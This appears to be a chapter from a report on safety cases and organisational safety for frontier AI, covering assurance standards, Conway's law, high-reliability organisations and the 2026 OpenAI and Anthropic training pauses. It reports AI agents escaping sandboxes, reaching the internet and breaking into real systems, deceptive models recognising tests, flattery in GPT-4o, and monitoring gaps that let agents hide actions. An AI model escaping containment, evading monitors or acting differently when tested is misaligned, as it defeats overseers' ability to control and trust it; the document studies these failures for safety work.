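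This approach has a good record in aviation. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system meets its safety requirements. Verification is mostly done by code review, automated analysis and testing, which are slow and expensive but well understood. Investigators have instead attributed accidents to flaws in the requirements or in the analysis behind them. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt properly with the danger of a fault in a single sensor.

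Trained weights break the trace from requirements to code, where the method has worked best. No line of code corresponds to a requirement such as "do not reveal patients' details", and no engineer can point to the weights that implement it. A reviewer working backwards cannot trace any of the weights to a requirement either. Code coverage also loses its meaning, because a few prompts can exercise nearly all the code that multiplies the weights. A tester could therefore report almost full coverage after learning very little about the model's behaviour.

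Newer standards have engineers trace a requirement to the training and test data that represent it, where they once traced it to code, and then to the trained component's measured performance. If a car's camera must recognise pedestrians at night, for example, engineers trace that requirement to pictures of pedestrians at night. A reviewer can check whether those pictures exist and how often the component fails on a separate set, but still can't tell why it succeeds.

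| Field | Document | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for AI components and their data, with an argument that the evidence is enough | Published in December 2024 as a specification, a step below a full standard |
| Aircraft | SAE ARP6983, also known as EUROCAE ED-324 | A development process for learned components | Still a draft in 2025 |
| Industry | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Sorts AI technologies by whether existing safety standards can cover them, can do so with extra methods, or cannot | Published in 2024 as a technical report, which contains no requirements |

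A fuller industrial specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was also still in preparation in 2025. These documents work better for a component with a defined job than for a general-purpose model, whose developer can't write most of the requirements the trace is supposed to start from.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's four questions

Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases. For frontier AI, they ask what the system is, how good it has to be, how its criticality should affect its development, and how much people should trust it.

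Bloomfield and Rushby think AI developers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. The US aviation authority certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software alone, because software can cause harm only through what it makes an aircraft do. For an AI service, the system includes its users and the way it receives updates. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed millions of computers in 2024. They accept that a model's developer doesn't know every way customers will use it, and conclude that the developers of each application must do much of the analysis and that the model's developer should ask which general claims would help those developers most.

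How good the system has to be depends on which harms people consider. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that the safety commitments AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 concentrate on malicious users of very powerful future systems. They would also consider faults that start inside the system, and the slower damage from AI that is merely good enough to replace people or not quite good enough to do the job. A developer can reasonably answer that it should deal with irreversible catastrophes first. But the 2026 incidents in which models left their test environments support considering internal faults too, because no malicious user caused them.

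They warn that a critical system may need confidence orders of magnitude higher than an ordinary one, and that more of the same everyday testing won't provide it. None of the company or government frameworks they examined mentioned guards outside the model. Most relied on adjusting the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. This criticism is now somewhat weaker. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI describes sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers around models in training, and says it relies on them more heavily than on alignment at that stage.

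Assurance 2.0 is a stricter form of safety case for deciding how much to trust a system. It aims for indefeasible assurance, meaning that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Its users deliberately look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they dealt with each one. They also consider the stakes of the decision, which are higher for publishing a model's weights than for giving the same model to 100 testers, because a developer can end the test but cannot take back published weights.

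In Assurance 2.0, evidence counts to the extent that it distinguishes a claim from its opposite. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive. An honest model passes a certain test 99% of the time, and a deceptive one passes 90% of the time because it usually recognises the test. If the model passes, their estimate should fall only from 10% to 9.2%. If deceptive models passed just 20% of the time, it should fall to 2.2%. Adding more tests that a deceptive model recognises would therefore hardly strengthen the safety case.

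Nobody can prove that every possible doubt has been found, so critics could call indefeasibility unattainable. In practice, reviewers have to answer the doubts that a serious search turns up and record any they cannot resolve, so that someone can decide whether to accept them. This standard is demanding for opaque models, and Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that AI assurance lacks the theories needed to support adequate claims about behaviour.

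They apply the same scrutiny to guaranteed safe AI, the proof-based approach described earlier. By their count, it covers only three of the eight steps in critical-systems engineering: describing the environment, setting safety requirements and verifying the system. It leaves out hazard analysis, validation of the requirements and the overall safety case, which they consider the most important and failure-prone steps. They acknowledge that its supporters may intend these steps to be implicit.

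### Early safety cases for frontier AI, and their critics

AI researchers began working on safety cases in earnest in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, where "safe enough" means the risk is not unacceptable. Anthropic published several sketches of safety cases that year, and expected that a full case could run to hundreds of pages, with far more detailed numbers and experimental designs. It doubted that anyone could mathematically guarantee an AI system's safety in the real world, and hoped instead for a clear argument that others could check, ideally with a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

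Feakins and colleagues think this work uses the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice. They mainly object that it focuses on the moment of release. They argue that aerospace engineers consider an engine safe because of careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests are only one step. An AI safety case based only on finding nothing wrong in tests of the finished model omits most of what would justify confidence.

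The criticism is fair for many early examples, but the 2024 proposal explicitly included training and fine-tuning in what developers should justify. AI developers also have a practical reason to emphasise tests of the finished model, because they discover many of its capabilities only after training, whereas aircraft engineers can predict much of an engine's behaviour from its design. Developers can still record how they chose the training data and rewards, which would have been relevant evidence about flattery in GPT-4o.

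A narrower complaint is that some published arguments have gaps in their logic. In one template, no reasoning connects the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. If the evidence is that a model failed 50 hacking exercises, the argument also needs to show that the exercises cover the relevant attacks, that the model used its full ability, and that criminals could not get better results with better tools. The template may be meant only as an outline, but defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) are most likely to be found in these missing steps.

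Other critics think that safety cases encourage bad reasoning. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI researcher Greenblatt would prefer developers to focus on gathering evidence, since a team that has to argue for safety may stop looking for danger. Safety engineers call this problem "paper safety". A well-known example is the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. A 2009 official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote its safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed from the start that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development and stays open to revision. This is good practice, but the Nimrod case shows that an established industry can fail to follow it.

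Lee and colleagues are more concerned with why classical safety cases fit AI badly. Engineers can usually freeze an aircraft component after approval, but a supplier may change an AI model without telling the organisation that rents it. The clinic could name the exact model version in its safety case's context, or use an argument that doesn't depend on the model's quality.

Some AI tasks also have no agreed correct answers to test against, so developers often argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. But the existing system may never have passed a safety assessment. Comparing average error rates can also mislead, even when the rates are accurate. Suppose clerks damage one booking in 2,000, spread over the year, and an agent damages one in 4,000. The agent might make all of its mistakes in one afternoon, faster than staff can repair them.

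Lee and colleagues aim to help developers build safety cases consistently. They classify the kinds of claim, argument and evidence, and provide reusable templates for common problems, such as updating a model. They also propose linking claims to live measurements, so that a change in the measurements prompts a review. Consistent safety cases would make missing steps easier to notice and arguments easier to compare. However, a template can't supply missing evidence, and a completed one may look more convincing than the evidence justifies.

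### What OpenAI wants developers to argue before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said the complexity that emerges at each new capability level makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

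The documentation would cover three areas. For alignment training, developers would show how they found faulty tasks and graders, and show that graders cannot read the model's reasoning. They would also measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and block further training if the rate crosses a set threshold, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. For containment, they would attack their own sandboxes using checkpoints from the training run, and keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions. For monitoring, they would show that their software catches known kinds of misbehaviour, and that a run pauses automatically if staff do not respond to a priority alert in time.

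*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest account of how people would challenge the argument. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent, to which the team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security vulnerability, a prepared plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

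The written dissent is a search for defeaters, and it partly answers Greenblatt's worry. The plan to pause addresses Feakins and colleagues' wish for a case that stays under review after approval. The guidelines also apply to training, which many earlier safety cases had neglected, but they cover only reinforcement learning and not internal or external deployment.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks that following all of the guidelines would be a great improvement but not a sufficient safety case for a very advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of risks, because the danger may be one that nobody listed. OpenAI's containment measures partly address this worry. A sandbox without internet access can block attacks that nobody has thought of, although the sandbox itself may have security holes.

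An outside review soon showed how such a defeater can arise. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training of its most advanced models on 1 October, after its own AI agents had tried to break out of the sandboxes and it had fixed the flaws they found. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Anyone who knew this would have given much less weight to a claim that "the monitor reported no misbehaviour". OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

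In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. No developer appears to have published a complete safety case for a frontier model by early December 2026, so outsiders can judge the guidelines but not the arguments OpenAI has made under them.

They may get to see some of the evidence. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the testing organisation Apollo Research will examine four claims and publish two reports:

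- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not lead them to do so.
- They have not attempted it during internal use.
- If they did, their reasoning would reveal it.

The two claims about tests and internal use depend heavily on the claim about reasoning. If a model could subvert its developers without leaving signs in its reasoning, finding no attempts in tests or internal use would be weak evidence that there had been none. A reviewer should therefore examine the evidence for readable reasoning especially carefully.

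OpenAI's leaders have also proposed when developers should have to make such an argument. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a capability threshold. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without reaching the threshold that would require a new safety case.

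## Organising hundreds of engineers around safety

A safety case depends on different teams sharing what they know, and the boundaries between teams tend to reappear in what they build. In 1968, the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own lines of communication. If one team at an AI company builds the harness and another builds the monitor, the product will probably have a separate harness and monitor, with an interface between them that reflects how well the two teams talk.

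In *The mirroring hypothesis*, Colfer and Baldwin (2016) explain Conway's law as a way to save effort. People whose tasks depend on each other have to solve problems together, so they tend to end up in the same conversation, office or firm. Researchers can test this by comparing a grid of dependencies between tasks with a grid of these ties between people. If Bob's task depends on Alice's, and Carol's is independent of both, the law predicts a tie between Alice and Bob but none with Carol.

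Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies. Among the descriptive studies of firms and industries, 70% strongly supported the law, 22% partly supported it and 8% did not. But 56% of the descriptive studies of open collaborative projects did not support it. Colfer and Baldwin think digital tools let people in such projects coordinate without the usual ties.

MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the Duality Between Product and Organizational Architectures*, compared pairs of products that did the same job, one from a commercial firm and the other from an open-source community. In every pair, the open-source community, which was more loosely connected, produced the more modular design. This supports Conway's law at the level of whole products, though individual volunteers whose work overlaps may never speak to each other.

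Neither result shows that an organisation's structure affects how well its software works. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, looked for such an effect in Windows Vista, which had over 50 million lines of code and several thousand developers. For each compiled file, they counted the engineers who had edited it and how many of them had since left the company. They also measured how far down the hierarchy they could find a manager whose staff had made more than 75% of the edits. A file had a clear owner if, for example, one junior manager's staff had made 190 of its 250 edits, but not if only a senior executive's whole division passed 75%.

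Nagappan and colleagues used eight measures of this kind to predict which files would fail, and did so more accurately than with measures of the code itself, such as its complexity or how much of it the tests covered. This is a correlation in one product. A file may attract many engineers and fail often because it is difficult, in which case giving it one owner would not prevent the failures.

Colfer and Baldwin found that firms that organise their teams to match a system's current technical structure can miss innovations that change how the parts fit together. In fast-moving industries, they recommend that people know about more of the system than they build. People also need this broader knowledge to notice hazards that arise between two teams' parts of the system.

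### A hazard that belongs to nobody

Suppose an AI company runs 500 coding agents, each taking an action every ten seconds. The harness sends a record of each action to a logging service, which passes it to the monitor. The harness team has promised that logging will never slow the agents down, so when the logging service is busy, records wait in a queue that holds 6,000. When the queue is full, the harness drops the oldest records. The monitoring team has promised to check every record it receives within a minute.

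The agents produce 50 records a second, but the logging service can handle only 40. The queue fills in ten minutes, and after that one action in five never reaches the monitor. The harness team and the monitoring team are both still meeting their specifications, and the monitoring team's dashboard shows that it has checked 100% of the records it received. Neither specification mentions the hazard, which is that agents are acting unobserved. An engineer who noticed it might not know whom to tell. The harness team could fix it by slowing the agents, and the monitoring team could fix it by paying for a bigger logging service, so each could reasonably think it was the other's job.

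A system-level safety owner is a named person responsible for a hazard instead of a component. She would start from the constraint that every action must reach the monitor within a minute, and give each team part of the work of meeting it. The harness would have to pause the agents once 2,000 records were waiting, since the logging service needs 50 seconds to clear that many. The monitoring team would have to compare the number of records with the number of actions. She would then have someone deliberately overload the logging service to test both measures.

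She also needs the power to hold back a release until they do, because otherwise she can only ask two busy teams for a favour. Even then, other engineers may start to treat safety as her job and stop looking for hazards themselves.

### Review, stopping and reporting

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the fullest recent account of how a developer organises this work. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices beyond what the law requires. OpenAI may therefore follow practices that the new document omits.

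Independent review means that someone with no stake in the schedule examines the argument for going ahead. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model's remaining risks are acceptable. The company writes down its justification, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate it. It says it may ask outside experts for their opinions, but does not commit to doing so.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, would go further and have risk estimated by a team that makes no decisions about it, because people who want to proceed may unconsciously lower the estimate. She cites a 1983 report by the US National Research Council that recommended keeping the two tasks distinct but did not recommend separate staff, who might communicate less. That is a serious worry because, according to Conway's law, systems tend to mirror the communication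 structure of the organisations that build them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed another arrangement, in which independent assessors would work inside the company with the same access as employees (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026). They could then not only find faults but also check repairs, which METR and Redwood Research had not been able to do when they published their review of OpenAI.

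Authority to stop work matters most for the junior staff who see a problem first. Toyota lets anyone on a production line pull a cord that halts it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes the same for training runs:

- Any member of the technical staff can halt a run at once through a single contact person, who stays away from the model so that it cannot manipulate them.
- Within an hour, whoever asked for the halt sends a written justification to the compliance and risk teams.
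- If the threat seems credible, the matter goes to the board within several more hours. The longer the halt lasts, the more senior the approval it needs.

Needless halts would waste little time. Ten false alarms of an hour and a half each would take up about 1% of the 1,440 hours in a 60-day run. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could abuse the power to halt a run, and offers a weaker version in which staff request a halt and a review team decides quickly. The OpenAI framework describes when the company will not deploy a model but gives no procedure for an employee to stop a training run.

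A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are useful to study because they are more common than accidents and reveal the same weaknesses. OpenAI lists automated monitoring, reports from employees and users, and notices from regulators or the press among the ways it may learn of an incident. It then decides how serious the incident is and whether the law requires a report. Its review of past activity after the Hugging Face incident suggests that much had gone unreported. According to The Straits Times, the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

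Some warnings are opinions about a risk, and managers can easily ignore those. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends an employee's formal disagreement to a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse would add a representative to speak for the employee, who could then stay anonymous. She also describes a system that US agencies use for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

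In incident analysis without blame, analysts assume that people did what seemed sensible at the time. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue after an alert. If an analyst asks who was at fault, the answers will be defensive, and the next person on call will learn to keep quiet. More useful questions are what the alert showed, how many false alarms came before it, and what consequences someone would have faced for stopping the evaluation. OpenAI says it determines the root cause, scope and impact of each incident. It "may" also write a retrospective "if needed", a weaker commitment than requiring one after every serious incident.

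Supplier controls extend these safety practices to people the company does not employ. OpenAI screens its contractors and hires outsiders to test its security, but its framework has no section on suppliers. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that Bun and many other programs use. An attacker could have used it to run code on other people's computers. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the bug in the source code by February, but nobody knew then that it was a security problem, and no new version had come out. Companies that used Brotli were already running the latest release, so this was another hazard that nobody was responsible for.

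UA.News reports that Anthropic is gradually replacing outside software with its own. This lets Anthropic control when fixes come out, but it also means Anthropic has more code to maintain and loses the help of the many outside programmers who look for bugs in a popular tool.

### Two standards for a project that builds AGI

OpenAI wrote its framework to satisfy existing law. Others have asked what an organisation would need before anyone should trust it to build AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote an early answer in 2017, which appeared almost unedited as Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. The six dimensions are:

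- trustworthy command, meaning leaders who can be relied on to make the crucial decisions well
- research closure, the ability to keep dangerous findings inside the project
- strong operational security against spies and thieves
- a commitment to the common good
- an alignment mindset, which MIRI's summary from 2017 splits into a "security mindset" and heavy priority for alignment work
- enough resources.

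MIRI added that the project should be far enough ahead of its rivals to spend substantial time on safety. Its developers should also be able to explain what problem each part of the AI solves, and should make only changes that keep this possible. In 2017, MIRI believed no project met all the conditions for operational adequacy.

Resources are no longer the obstacle, since Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. OpenAI reports that it encrypts the weights of unreleased models and requires several people to approve access to them, and Anthropic reports that it trains sensitive models on isolated computers. It is much harder for a company to show in a document that its leaders are trustworthy and committed to the common good. Nobody is close to explaining what each part of a frontier model does. Research closure, which means keeping dangerous findings inside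 the project, also conflicts with independent review, because every assessor with an employee's access could leak them. A project would have to decide which protects it more.

Hastings-Woodhouse instead considers a single project controlled by the US government. She interviewed experts and proposed seven safety features for it, without taking a position on whether it should exist.

| Feature | What she asks for | What OpenAI or Anthropic has reported |
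|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Urgent channels for warnings and a process that resolves dissent | OpenAI's staff can report possible incidents |
| Pauses | Any technical employee can halt training, and a restart needs a safety case | Both have paused work, and OpenAI wants safety cases for training |
| Board | Technical experts with legal power to approve or forbid large training runs | A board committee at OpenAI oversees important changes to the framework |
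| Audit and risk monitoring | One team tests the safeguards and another estimates the risk | OpenAI has its advisory group and some outside reviews |
| Geopolitics | Plans for stolen weights, military threats and internal power grabs | Mainly a task for governments |
| Verification | Technology to check that countries keep an agreement to limit AI | Mainly a task for governments |
| Automated research | Limits on using AI to speed up AI research | Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for this |

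The largest difference is in who can stop the project from proceeding. Hastings-Woodhouse would require approval from a supermajority of the board before and after pretraining, before internal use, and whenever the model gained new permissions. She says nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. Because developers may be able to train such models before anyone can make that case, she concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

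A single project could set its limits without worrying that a rival company would ignore them. But a government would probably start such a project to beat another country, and she recognises that fear of losing could tempt the leaders to accept a risk of catastrophe. Her precedents come from nuclear regulators, intelligence agencies and factories, where people know much better than in AI what a dangerous state looks like.

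### Whether good organisation can prevent accidents

All these measures assume that better procedures prevent accidents, which the sociologist Charles Perrow doubted. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next before anyone can intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light suggested it had closed, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water that the reactor needed. Adding safety devices makes such a system more complex. Perrow thought society should abandon some of these technologies, including nuclear power.

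From the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that had surprisingly few accidents with dangerous equipment. They called these high-reliability organisations. On aircraft carriers, they found that crews trained constantly and several people checked the same thing. In an emergency, decisions passed to whoever knew most, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing, and officers praised people who reported their own mistakes.

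The two positions are hard to test against each other. Perrow did not say how soon an accident would come, so a good record does not refute him. If an organisation with good procedures has an accident, its admirers can say that it was not highly reliable. Dulac, Marais and Leveson criticised both sides. They pointed out that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are less tightly coupled than Perrow's examples, and that engineers can often reduce complexity and coupling by design.

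AI developers also lack some of the conditions that made the carriers safe. A carrier's crew practises the same landings thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, whereas frontier models change every few months. A company in a race has little time to learn how its current system fails before it builds the next one. Byrnes, whose former colleagues built equipment that had to work the first time, considers the lack of engineering discipline an indictment of OpenAI and the other companies racing to build AGI.

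### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

The 2026 pauses are the best public evidence of what these companies do when safety conflicts with their schedules. The lengths of the August pauses in the table come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

| Company and date | What it stopped | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability |
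| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Its models had broken into real systems during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | More time for security and alignment, with no incident |

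The public accounts present all four as the companies' own decisions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the reasons for the August pause, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. The September incident happened after OpenAI had restarted the last of the paused work. The new safeguards did not prevent it, a failure Perrow might have predicted.

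OpenAI then looked for its own weaknesses, as a high-reliability organisation would. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of the search, in which its agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. After the repairs described earlier, OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a more difficult route may remain.

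The number of flaws fixed is a poor guide to how many are left. Two teams of agents searching separately could provide an estimate. If each finds 20 flaws and 10 of them are the same, each team has found half of what the other found, which suggests that each has found about half of all the flaws. The total is then roughly 40 (20 × 20 / 10). The teams have found 30 between them, so about 10 remain. If similar agents tend to find the same flaws, the true number is higher.

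The incidents fit neither theory neatly, because Perrow and the Berkeley researchers studied valves, aircraft and crews, which don't search for a way around a barrier as an AI agent can. But the companies' most useful responses support the view that design can reduce both complexity and coupling. Cutting off internet access reduces complexity by removing many possible interactions at once, and a pause reduces coupling by giving people time between events.

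Anthropic's November delay goes further because no accident forced it. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that pretraining will move from November to January. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic also won't use it to research ways to make later models more capable. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers have already moved from building capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects continue, which will recover some of the lost time.

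Both companies want rules that would bind their competitors too. OpenAI said its September pause put it at a disadvantage to competitors, and Amodei argues that only a law can make everyone comply. Until such a law exists, a company that pauses decides for itself when it has done enough. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January.
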